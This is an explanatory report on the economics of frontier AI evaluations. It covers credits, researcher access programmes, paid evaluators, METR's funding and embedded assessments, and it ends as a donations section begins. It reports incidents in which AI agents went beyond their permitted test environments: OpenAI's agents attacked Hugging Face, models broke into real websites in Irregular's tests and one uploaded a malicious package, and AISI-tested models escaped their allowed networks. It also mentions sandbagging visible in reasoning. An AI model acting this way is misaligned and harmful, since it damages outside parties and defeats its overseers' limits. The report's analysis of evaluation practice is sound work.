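# Who pays for frontier model evaluations: developers, government institutes and independent evaluators

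## What testing a frontier model costs and who takes part

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that train these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, want to know before release whether a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and whether it behaves in ways that would make it hard to control. To find out, they run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards work. Government institutes, nonprofits, specialist companies and university groups also run evaluations, partly because a developer has a stake in the results of its own tests.

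Developers pay for their own testing and for some of the outside testing. Governments, philanthropic donors and research funders pay for much of the rest. The value of each payer's contribution depends on what an evaluation consists of and which parts are expensive.

### From access to publication

An outside evaluator can usually get access to a released model with a paid account. The evaluator's software sends text to the model through a programming interface (an API), and the developer charges by the token, a chunk of text somewhat shorter than a word. If the model is unreleased, the developer has to agree to provide access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's terms, under which assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and then receive early versions of the model.

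The next step is to write the tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, describes its early practice in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its staff start from a pathway to harm and write tasks that stand in for steps along it, since testing the harm itself would be dangerous. Some tasks are questions, and others are for agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps unaided. In a "capture the flag" task, for example, the agent has to break into a target computer system and find a hidden piece of text. The evaluator also needs a baseline, such as the scores of human experts or earlier models, because the results mean little without one.

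Evaluators use a lot of trial and error to get closer to what a determined user could extract from a model. They try different prompts and tools, sometimes train the model further, and look for ways around its safeguards. This work is called elicitation. AISI keeps the tasks it uses for elicitation separate from the tasks it scores, because scoring the model on the same tasks would inflate the result.

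Grading is simple in capture-the-flag tasks, where the agent either finds the flag or doesn't. For open-ended answers, a domain expert has to write a rubric, a second model applies it, and AISI checks that model's grades against human ones. Two slower methods rely on people throughout. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model. In an uplift study, researchers compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

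AISI expected its quick automated tests to take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting, and the expert-heavy work to take several weeks. It planned to start the slower tests only when the quick ones produced worrying results, and it said tight timelines before a release were a key difficulty. Developers usually see the findings before they are published. OpenAI reviews and approves what its assessors publish, for confidentiality and accuracy, and often summarises their findings in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model.

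### Where the money goes

Model use is the cost documented most clearly in published accounts. It covers the scored runs, the elicitation runs before them and often the grading. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a project for pooling evaluation results, assumed that a grading model adds 60% to the number of tokens used. Grading's share varies a lot. In PaperBench, agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) put the cost of the model's runs on this benchmark at about $8,000 and the cost of grading at $1,320.

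Staff build the tasks, fix them when they break, read the transcripts and write the report. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, assumed expert labour cost $150 an hour when it compared the costs of AI agents and humans, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At that rate, one person working 40 hours a week would cost $36,000 for six weeks.

Outside experts add to the cost. They include virologists who write rubrics, security specialists who attack the safeguards, and people who take the test to provide a human baseline. METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks with an eight-hour limit, used 71 attempts by human experts for its baseline. If every attempt had taken the full eight hours at $150 an hour, the baseline alone would have cost about $85,000.

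Agents also need computers to act on. These may be ordinary rented machines, simulated corporate networks or the specialised chips (GPUs) that train models. In OpenAI's MLE-Bench, an agent enters 75 data-science competitions, with 24 hours on a GPU for each. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that the GPU time for one pass costs about $2,700, and that the total including model use is roughly $5,500. Testing also requires isolated environments, protected storage for hazardous questions and controls on which staff can access an unreleased model. Published cost estimates rarely list these security measures separately.

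API credits are prepaid or free use of a model through its programming interface. They cover the model use in scored runs and elicitation, and in grading if the grader is a model from the same developer. They don't cover wages for virologists and engineers, GPU rental or physical security.

### An illustrative bill

How much credits help therefore depends on model use's share of the total cost. Suppose an evaluator has 200 tasks and lets the model try each one five times, since a single attempt is a poor guide to how often it succeeds. At 2 million tokens a run, the 1,000 runs use 2 billion tokens, which cost $20,000 at $10 per million. Three people working on the test for six weeks at METR's rate cost another $108,000. Free model use would save this team less than a sixth of the total cost.

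Tests can be far cheaper than that. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, also used about 1,000 runs per model, but they averaged only 150,000 tokens, and most of the models were inexpensive ones. Its estimates range from $50 to $500 per model. (They look rough: its own token counts and prices give $1,050 for the dearest model.)

If the tasks are long and each run takes 100 million tokens, the same 1,000 runs use 100 billion tokens and cost $1 million, though spending on wages may hardly change.

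The round figure of $10 per million tokens is about right for someone paying full price on every token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, which averages exactly $10 when one token in sixteen is output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model of that name at $10 and $50.

Most agent tests get a discount on much of their input. At each step, the software typically sends the model the whole record of the run so far, most of which the model has just processed. Developers charge far less for such "cached" text, only $0.20 per million tokens on Fable 5.2. In *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), a benchmark of long-lived agents, about 64% of the agents' input tokens came from the cache. Applying that share to Fable 5.2, and assuming that one token in twenty is output and that writing to the cache is free, gives an average of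 $4.86 per million tokens. Actual bills can be lower. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that a 100-million-token run cost roughly $85, or $0.85 per million tokens, on two older Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Heavy caching probably explains the lower figure.

| Price per million tokens | 1,000 runs of 2 million tokens | 1,000 runs of 100 million tokens |
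|---|---|---|
| $10, the illustration | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $4.86, Fable 5.2 with 64% of input cached | $9,700 | $486,000 |
| $0.85, AISI's cost on Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | $1,700 | $85,000 |

The bottom-left figure is probably too low, since short runs have less old text to reuse. The right-hand column is too high because it assumes that every run uses its whole allowance, when many stop early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, with a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. AISI attributes the expense to needing many tasks and several repeats of each. A million dollars is therefore a high estimate for a test of this kind.

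An evaluator short of money could set a lower token limit, but that changes the result and can make a dangerous model look safe. About 8% of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success also rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the budget, so each further gain costs twice as much as the one before. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated how long a cyber task (measured by the time a skilled human would need) the best current models could complete four times in five. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Larger budgets don't improve results on every test. On a benchmark of health questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget.

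Longer tasks use more tokens. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. Even at $0.85 per million tokens, a thousand runs of a billion tokens each would cost $850,000. Free credits are a convenience for question sets and short tasks if a team already has the money for salaries, but they can determine whether long agent tasks are run at all. Newer models increasingly need to be tested on these long tasks.

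### Who takes part

Developers' own teams run most published evaluations. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, says that internal teams carry out the risk assessment and that outsiders may confirm it, test the same claims by other methods, or add expertise and capacity the developer lacks. The report says that outside assessments complement internal processes and do not replace them. It adds that few outside organisations can do this work to the required standard, and that repeating a developer's tests in full takes substantial time and computing.

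No developer appears to have published how much money it spends on evaluating its own models. The closest figures are in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how the company divides up its computing. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Nobody can derive an evaluation budget from that figure, because safety work includes much besides evaluations and a share of computing leaves out salaries and outside contracts.

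Government institutes test models with public money. Besides AISI, they include CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre within the standards agency NIST. CAISI ran the Chinese model Kimi K3 through a simulated attack on a corporate network ten times, allowing 100 million tokens per attempt. NIST reported that the model completed 17 of the 32 steps on average. In the European Union, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models and draws on outside technical help.

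Nonprofits often combine several kinds of support. Donations fund METR, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. Commercial evaluators charge for their work. One, the security company Irregular, has tested models for OpenAI and worked with AISI on the token-budget study.

University groups tend to have the least to spend. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that runs many agents through the same benchmarks, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models, with a single pass for each combination of model and benchmark. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that eight passes, enough to show how reliable the agents are, would cost roughly $320,000. The same article says developers, academics and auditors keep paying for the same tests because hardly anyone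 shares detailed results. Better sharing would reduce the cost of evaluating released models, but evaluators would still have to run the tests on new ones.

### Cash, in-kind support and access

Evaluators can spend cash on any part of an evaluation, but they can't redirect in-kind support, which is donated model use, computing or staff time, to other needs. Credits from one developer don't work on another developer's models, so a group that wants to compare several needs several donors or its own budget. Donors and recipients usually value credits at list price, which is a poor guide to what they cost the developer to provide, or to what an evaluator with bulk discounts and heavy caching would otherwise have paid.

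OpenAI offers its outside assessors payment, subsidised model use or both, and says no payment depends on the results. Some assessors decline the money.

Being able to pay for an evaluation doesn't guarantee access to the model. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, without asking permission, and anyone can pay the list price to use Fable 5.2. But Anthropic automatically sends many questions about biology and cybersecurity to weaker models, so a customer testing for dangers in those areas may be testing a different model. Security and life-science teams can apply for adjusted safeguards, and Anthropic decides who qualifies.

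Some developers offer outside evaluators deeper access by agreement. OpenAI has let some assessors test models before release, use versions with fewer safeguards and read the model's written reasoning, which may contain signs of deliberate underperformance that the final answers do not show. Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This access is not sold publicly, so an evaluator with a large grant but no agreement with the developer still has to wait until a model is released to test it.

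## Free model access and API credits from developers

Developers give outside evaluators free use of their models, usually as API credits, and sometimes access to models and systems that the public can't use. Researchers can apply for credits through open programmes, which make small grants on standard terms. Developers choose a few evaluators for deeper access and negotiate the terms with them.

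### Open researcher programmes

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all run programmes that give researchers free API credits. A researcher fills in a form about the project and waits for the next review. If the company approves the application, it adds credits to the researcher's account, which otherwise works much like a paying customer's. The main terms appear in Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* and Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*.

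| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers in AI safety and alignment | People at universities or research organisations, and nonprofits that do research | Faculty, staff and PhD students at academic institutions |
| Credit | $1,000, more in rare cases | Up to $1,000 | Amount not stated; higher rate limits as well |
| Review | First Monday of each month | March, June, September and December | Monthly |
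| Models | Standard public models | Public models | Gemini models |
| How it ends | No expiry date stated | Unused credits lapse after 12 months | Google can remove credits at its discretion |

Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month. It replies only to applicants it approves, and it reserves the right to reject anyone without giving a reason. A research programme with many members submits one application and shares the credits among them.

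OpenAI's schedule is slower. Credits arrive four to six weeks after a decision, so someone who applies in early April may not have them until August. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the company won't top up a grant or move it to a new institution, so in either case the researcher has to apply again.

Google lists evaluations and benchmarks first among its preferred topics, but it accepts only people at academic institutions, which probably rules out an independent nonprofit such as METR. Google also offers separate cloud credits, which can pay for the machines an agent uses. Under Google's *Application guidelines*, academics submit a research proposal and a cost estimate, and Google promises a decision in six to eight weeks in most cases.

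A $1,000 grant pays for little agent testing. At $10 per million tokens, it covers one run of 100 million tokens or 50 runs of 2 million, and a full test might need 1,000 runs. Even at the $0.85 per million that AISI paid on older models, it covers only 11 runs of 100 million tokens. The grant is more useful for small safety benchmarks like Risky-Bench, or for a PhD student with a narrow question about a released model.

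For anyone who studies dangerous capabilities, the usage rules are a bigger obstacle than the amount of credit. A test of whether a model will help with a cyberattack can look to the developer just like a customer's real request for such help. Anthropic gives programme members no exemption from its usage policy, and its enforcement team acts against any account whose rate of violations passes a threshold. OpenAI also applies its ordinary policies, and tells researchers who think they lost their accounts by mistake to appeal. This is in tension with OpenAI's own list of research topics, which includes how people could misuse its systems and how to red-team them.

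Anthropic offers two alternatives. A researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to seek an exemption internally, which favours people with contacts at the company. People who specialise in breaking safeguards can apply to its bug bounty, which rewards them for the flaws they find.

OpenAI has made a much bigger offer to academics, but for a different purpose. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported that the company would give 100,000 researchers free use of its advanced models through 2027, in the hope of breakthroughs in science, mathematics and engineering.

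### Negotiated access

Anthropic keeps its non-public models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships", which are separate from the credit programme. OpenAI works with chosen assessors in a similar way. Once the two sides have agreed on confidentiality and on what the evaluator will test, the developer sets up access. OpenAI normally offers models that are ready for release, and adds more when a particular test calls for it:

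- Early checkpoints are saved versions of a model from before its release. They give the evaluator more time, although the final version may behave differently.
- Versions with fewer safeguards let the evaluator measure what the model knows. A model that refuses every question about pathogens reveals little about its knowledge of them. OpenAI's biology and cybersecurity assessors tested models both with and without safeguards.
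- Raw chain of thought is the model's written reasoning, which the developer usually hides from customers.
- Under zero data retention, the developer doesn't store the evaluator's prompts or the model's answers. This helps keep the test questions private and out of later training data.

For METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026), OpenAI provided access to the final checkpoint, to a version without the usual safeguards, and to the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for its agent software and updated answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. The guide and the answers took OpenAI staff time, and a grant of credits would not have included them.

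Sometimes the developer runs the expensive experiment itself and gives outsiders the results to check. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outside groups have the equipment for such training. OpenAI therefore spent several weeks sharing its methods and test records with assessors, and changed the final procedure in response to some of their advice. The assessors avoided a large computing bill, but had no experiment of their own to compare with OpenAI's.

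Free access also creates costs that the list price of the tokens doesn't include, because the evaluator has to protect whatever the developer shares. METR's (2026) account of its confidentiality rules describes six levels of sensitivity. At the strictest levels, only the staff directly involved know which developer's model is under test, and they refer to it by a codename. In a security update, METR (2026) reported that hackers probed its systems in May 2026, apparently seeking money and perhaps access to frontier models. METR shut down nearly all its public-facing services while it worked out the extent of the attack. It has since hired a security lead, bought more help from outside consultants and begun planning to hire a full-time security engineer.

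Even after the model comes out, the developer decides who may use the version without safeguards or read the raw reasoning.

### METR's free tokens

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does, however, use "significant free tokens".

In the summer, OpenAI let METR investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during an internal test, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free credits. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read and delegated much of the reading to AI agents.

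That sum is far larger than the likely wage bill. The report names three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. If all three had worked full time from the first visit to publication four weeks later, their labour would have cost $72,000 at METR's rate of $150 an hour. Credits can pay for most of an evaluation when models do much of the analysis and are also the subject of the study.

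In the other episode, attackers stole a METR key for public models in March 2026 and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, which a developer had granted for free. METR says it didn't notice sooner because its staff were used to heavy usage and spurious error messages, its dashboard didn't show everyone the relevant data, and nobody could set a spending limit on that kind of key. METR also wasn't paying for the tokens, so it had no natural ceiling on spending. A group paying for its own usage would probably have caught the problem earlier.

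Neither figure is an annual total, and neither shows what the developers gave up.

### How credits differ from payment

An extra token costs a developer little more than electricity when it has idle chips, but when every chip is busy, the cost is whatever the developer could have earned by selling that capacity. That may be close to list price, though an unreleased model has no list price. A high rate limit (permission to send many requests at once) may therefore be a costly gift in itself at busy times. OpenAI gave METR unusually high limits for the Hugging Face investigation.

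The value to the evaluator is different again. Suppose a group receives $400,000 in credits and would have spent $100,000 of its own money on tokens without them. The credits free up $100,000 for salaries or anything else, just as a cash gift of that size would. The remaining $300,000 pays for testing the group wanted but wouldn't have bought.

Free tokens are partly equivalent to cash. They are closer to cash when an evaluator uses them for engineering and general research, as METR does, because those are ordinary running costs. METR accurately states that it takes no money from AI companies, but the companies do cover some of its costs.

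There is still a reasonable case for treating credits differently from fees. Staff salaries don't depend directly on credits, and an evaluator with enough cash can replace credits for public models by paying the list price. METR's *Updates* reports that the organisation raised $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, and the $400,000 in the Hugging Face case equals about 0.6% of that. But a university group with a benchmark that costs $40,000 to run may have to drop the project if it doesn't get credits.

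Developers don't sell non-public access, so METR's large budget would be of little help if OpenAI refused to grant it. Well-funded groups are more likely to depend on developers for permission to get this kind of access, while small groups are more likely to depend on them for credits.

Developers can also withdraw in-kind support more easily than money. They can't readily recover a cash grant that the evaluator has already spent, and a contract for paid work normally entitles the evaluator to its fee. But a developer can withdraw credits halfway through a project, or end negotiated access by not inviting the evaluator next time. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the exercise, including its offer of a "silent exit option" to participants.

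Developers have reasons to keep some outside testing going. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that many developers' safety policies provide for it, and that the code of practice under the EU AI Act requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators. These provisions help evaluators as a group more than any single evaluator, since a developer can usually turn to another.

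### Embedded assessments

Charnock and colleagues propose a deeper form of access, in which evaluators work inside the developer, usually at its offices, and can use internal systems, read documents and question staff much as an employee could. They argue that some risks depend on how a company uses its own models. An evaluator with only API access can test how a model responds, but can't check whether the company supervises its internal agents properly or what those agents have permission to do.

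The proposal is also meant to improve security. Remote testing often requires the developer to issue credentials that work over the internet, and thieves can steal them. Someone stole a key from METR, though it gave access only to public models. An evaluator working on site can use a company laptop under the company's own controls.

Under the proposed terms, the developer and the evaluators sign an agreement before work starts. Evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or senior alignment work. The developer grants requests for more access unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it must explain. In return, evaluators accept vetting, activity logs and limits on what they can take away. Charnock and colleagues want these assessments to run continuously, because findings about internal systems go out of date quickly.

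The early trials were much smaller. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the company's system for monitoring internal agents. The Hugging Face investigation was planned for two days at OpenAI but took six, because OpenAI twice invited the team back to resolve gaps in the data. OpenAI set the range of dates the team could examine, and the team couldn't query the main model involved. In October METR published the results of a third exercise, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring.

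Anthropic plans to host outside evaluators and give them ongoing access, desks and laptops. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has presented the plan as a unilateral commitment. Sam Altman of OpenAI has also promised employee-like access, while Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. The commitments are voluntary, so a company can presumably abandon them.

The developer bears the cost of hosting evaluators. It has to vet them, provide equipment and supervised workspace, and take engineers, lawyers, security staff and managers away from other work. Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits to substantially outweigh these costs. Much of the preparation resembles what a company does for a new employee, and the findings could help the developer meet legal reporting duties or avoid an expensive incident. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had temporarily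 slowed its model development.

The evaluator contributes its staff. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators to bear the heavier relative burden, but in discussing costs they don't specify who should pay the wages. They say evaluators should avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess, which seems to rule out large fees and leaves it unclear whether large gifts of credits are acceptable. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI supplied the credits and METR took no fee, so METR had to pay for the labour from its own funds.

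The wages of evaluators stationed permanently at AI developers would be affordable. At $150 an hour, one full-time evaluator costs about $300,000 a year. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and placing two evaluators at each of four AI developers would cost about $2.4 million a year. Finding eight suitable people may be harder, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluation organizations may have to take staff off pre-deployment testing and research to fill the posts.

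## Evaluation companies paid by developers

Some outside evaluators charge for their work, and the developer whose model they test usually pays. In these cases, the developer chooses the evaluator, agrees the scope of the test with it, supplies the model and decides how much of the results to include in the system card.

### The terms of the contract

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors because, it says, the field needs stable funding. It says some decline because of their "organizational philosophy", and it doesn't list the ones that accept. Readers of an OpenAI system card can't tell whether an assessor it mentions received a fee, free tokens or nothing, unless the assessor publishes its own policy on payment, as METR does.

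OpenAI's rule against tying payment to results prohibits the most obvious abuse, a bonus for a reassuring report. But a firm that depends on fees also has to consider whether its report will affect its chances of getting the next contract, which the rule doesn't address.

In contract extracts that OpenAI has published, the assessor is a "Supplier" whose work product is confidential. The terms of the agreement are also confidential, which helps explain why fees stay secret. The supplier may use its work for non-commercial research and academic publication if OpenAI approves the text in writing beforehand. Another extract, apparently from an agreement with researchers, is less restrictive. Most confidentiality obligations end after two years, and researchers can publish non-commercial results without approval if they come from the publicly released version of the model. Researchers on those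 terms could repeat a test after the release and publish the results, but too late to influence the release.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing any of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and that regulators and the public rarely see the clauses on scope, access and publication. Some of the paper's co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, so they know these contracts from the evaluator's side. System cards don't supply the missing details. Some name the evaluator, while others mention outside testing only in general terms. Google DeepMind often reports third-party testing without naming the testers. Readers also usually can't tell whether a developer commissioned a test and then left it out of the system card.

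### When developers ask for outside testing

The Frontier Model Forum thinks outside assessment is most valuable when a model is near or past a capability threshold, or when the developer is introducing a new kind of safeguard. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help substantially with making a biological weapon, at which the developer's safety policy requires extra protection. The Forum also says outsiders can help with highly specialised or classified subjects, where a developer may lack data or expertise. For a model far below the thresholds, it says a targeted check of the developer's own work may be enough.

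This is a reasonable way to ration a scarce service, but it normally relies on the developer's own tests to show how close a model is to a threshold, and an outsider might find errors in those tests. On the Forum's reasoning, a developer that wrongly placed its model well below a threshold would buy the lightest check when it needed a thorough one.

Outsiders who only add expertise or capacity to a developer's own assessment are not checking the developer. A biosecurity specialist may improve the assessment considerably, but the developer still draws the conclusions.

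The Forum lists "sustainable funding models for assessment services" among the work still to do, and warns that the field can't reach the necessary depth and scale without clear economic models. It doesn't say who should pay.

### What developers buy

System cards and news reports tend to call all of these organisations evaluators, although developers buy quite different services from them.

Apollo Research and SecureBio mostly use their own methods to produce evidence for or against a safety claim. Apollo focuses on deception by models, and Brundage and colleagues describe it as a nonprofit with roughly 15 to 20 staff. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, assesses biological risks, and OpenAI cites its Virology Capabilities Test among the outside evaluations for GPT-5. OpenAI's policy implies that it has offered both organisations compensation, but doesn't show whether either accepted.

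OpenAI also recruits individual specialists to judge its models. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a panel of experts tested biological scenarios they had devised on a version of the model that never refuses. They rated how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves, compared with a novice. OpenAI used their ratings in its own assessment of whether to release the models.

The private companies Gray Swan and Haize Labs specialise in attacking safeguards, as does the nonprofit FAR.AI. OpenAI treats this work, known as red teaming, as separate from assessment. Red teaming is meant to stress-test particular safeguards and generate data for building new evaluations. The commercial incentive is better here than in most work paid for by the client. Developers want to learn about holes in their defences before criminals do, so attackers earn further contracts by finding them and may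 look like poor value if they find none. However, this incentive applies only to telling the client, and a developer may be much less keen for the public to hear about the holes.

Safeguard testers also have a fairly narrow brief. According to Brundage and colleagues, they often examine how well one system resists attack, but seldom whether the developer would notice someone splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts. To test this realistically, they would have to act like ordinary customers, without special treatment, and break the developer's terms of use.

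Scale AI's main business has been selling training data to AI developers. It also evaluates models and has an agreement with the US government to do so. In 2025 Meta, itself a model developer, bought 49% of the company for about $14 billion.

When an evaluation company also sells data or security products to the developer whose model it tests, a harsh result could lose it the product contract, which may be worth far more than the test. The company may also be assessing its own work. If the developer trains a model on attacks bought from the company, and the company later tests the model with similar attacks, a good score may only show that the model has learned the attacks it was trained on.

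### Irregular

Of these companies, Irregular has the most public financial information. It tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks and how well they withstand them. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded it in 2023. Its original name was Pattern Labs Inc., according to SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025). Its first large funding round, in September 2025, raised $80 million in seed and Series A money. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the company's law firm, lists Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures as the lead investors and Swish Ventures and several individuals as other participants.

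The round valued Irregular at $450 million, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026). A year later, before the deal was final, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported that the company was raising money at a $1.5 billion valuation in a round led by Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital. Thrive also led a $6.6 billion investment in OpenAI in 2024, so if the deal closes, Irregular will share a major investor with one of the companies it tests.

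Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* gives the company's income only as "millions in annual revenue", with no breakdown by client or service. The company had about 50 employees by September 2026. At METR's hourly rate, their wages would come to about $15 million a year. Fees may well not cover that, in which case venture investors are paying for part of the testing. The $80 million alone would cover those wages for about five years. Investors will want the company to grow, which it can do by selling more to the same few developers or by selling them something besides tests.

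Irregular's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and it also works with the UK government on the cyber abilities of frontier models. *Partnering with Irregular*, a flattering account by its investor Sequoia Capital, says the company designs defences and writes compliance standards and roadmaps for customers. It also says that Anthropic and the UK government both use SOLVE, Irregular's framework for cyber evaluations. Government and developer tests may therefore share some assumptions, even when different people pay for them.

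Nevo told Globes that Irregular now also helps train the labs' models to be safer, so it could end up evaluating its own work. A company that sells defences also has some reason to find that models are dangerous, since alarming results are good for sales. Its bias therefore needn't always favour the client.

### One faulty test and four clients

In May 2026, models from four developers broke into real computer systems during Irregular's tests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the scenario behind most of the incidents, in which the model had to help a malicious employee steal data from a company's production database. Irregular's engineers made up a name for the company and failed to notice that it matched a real domain. The test environment was supposed to be a closed simulation but had internet access by mistake, and in a handful of runs the models attacked the real website.

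Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and that the models used methods most frontier models have mastered. Some of the consequences were still serious. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that in one of them, Anthropic's model uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems.

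Anthropic found signs of the problem while analysing its own data and alerted Irregular, which hadn't caught it, according to Globes. The speed of the work probably made the problem harder to spot. Irregular says a typical job involves thousands of simulations or more, on the new model and at least one older model for comparison, with results due in 48 to 72 hours. At ten minutes per run, one person would need more than eight working weeks to read 2,000 runs. Irregular has since promised more manual review and better monitoring of its logs.

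The public learned about the fault in stages. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on July 30, and OpenAI followed on August 4 and Meta that same week. On August 7, Martin reported that Irregular had declined to say whether any other client was affected. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular then said all four cases were the same issue and that it had told the relevant developers in late July. Irregular had therefore probably told Google before declining to answer the question in August. It published its own account only after every affected customer had commented, "out of respect for their respective processes".

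AISI, which is publicly funded, also had an accident at about the same time. Models that had deliberately been given internet access went outside the simulated networks they were allowed to attack. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and told OpenAI on August 3. AISI had published its own account by the next day. The comparison is imperfect because Irregular had four clients with separate investigations under way, and an unpaid evaluator under a strict confidentiality agreement might also have kept quiet. Still, a supplier has an obvious reason to let its customers speak first, and in Irregular's case the public waited seven weeks to learn that four apparent failures had one cause.

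Constantin argues that this changes what the incidents mean. If four developers had independently lost control of their models, that would be evidence about the models, but one badly configured test is a supplier management problem. The same concentration could also do less visible harm. If a flaw in a popular test hid a dangerous ability, several system cards could repeat the same false reassurance, and readers would mistake them for independent evidence.

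Irregular doesn't seem to have lost any business over the affair. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would keep working with it, and Nevo told Globes that the publicity had done no damage. One explanation is that the clients accepted part of the blame. Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, including internet access, reduced safeguards and the conditions for stopping. Another explanation is that developers had few other evaluators to hire. I expect both contributed.

 

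### The case for and against developer fees

The simplest argument for fees is that developers create the risk and profit from the model, so they should pay to have it checked. Fees also leave donations and public money for work that no developer would commission. An evaluator with regular clients can employ specialists permanently, whereas one that depends on occasional grants may have to rebuild its team for each project. Ten specialists at $300,000 each cost $3 million a year, and people who understand both cyberattacks and language models have other job offers.

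Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier safety evaluation. They argue that most governments struggle to hire enough experts and to keep up with new models, so private organisations should do most of the auditing while public bodies set the rules and supervise.

The same paper also sets out the main objection, which is that when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they assess, their work can decline into rubber-stamping. It says this happened in financial auditing before 2008. This can happen without anyone acting dishonestly, because an evaluator makes many small judgements, such as how long to keep trying to elicit a dangerous ability or how strongly to word a conclusion, and a wish to keep the client could bias each one slightly.

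The pressure is worse when an evaluator has few clients. An accounting firm that loses one client usually has hundreds left, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. Irregular has four of these companies as known clients, and each probably accounts for a large share of its testing revenue.

Refusing fees removes only part of this pressure, since even METR depends on developers for access. But METR could fall out with a developer and still pay its staff, while a company that relied on the same developer for a third of its income might have to lay people off. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators "may face" such pressure, and because the contracts are secret, a softened finding would be hard to detect.

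Fees also shape which questions an evaluator asks. A firm hired to test a model's hacking skills can do the job honestly and well without looking at how the developer supervises its own use of the model, because nobody has paid it to look. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments concentrate on models and give little attention to how developers govern risk. Developers have little commercial reason to commission an outside assessment of their safety culture, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no frontier developer that had undergone an explicit one.

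Much of the difficulty comes from the developer choosing the evaluator, which can be separated from paying for the evaluation. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, recommend accrediting evaluators and using brokers to connect them with developers. Depending on how much say the broker had, a developer could still pay for the test but have less control over who ran it.

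## Donations to nonprofit evaluators

Donations let an evaluator pay its staff without selling anything to the companies it assesses. METR relies almost entirely on donations, while other nonprofits combine them with paid work for developers. But some of the field's largest donors have invested in Anthropic or have close personal ties to it, and critics argue that their donations also create a conflict of interest.

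### How the money arrives

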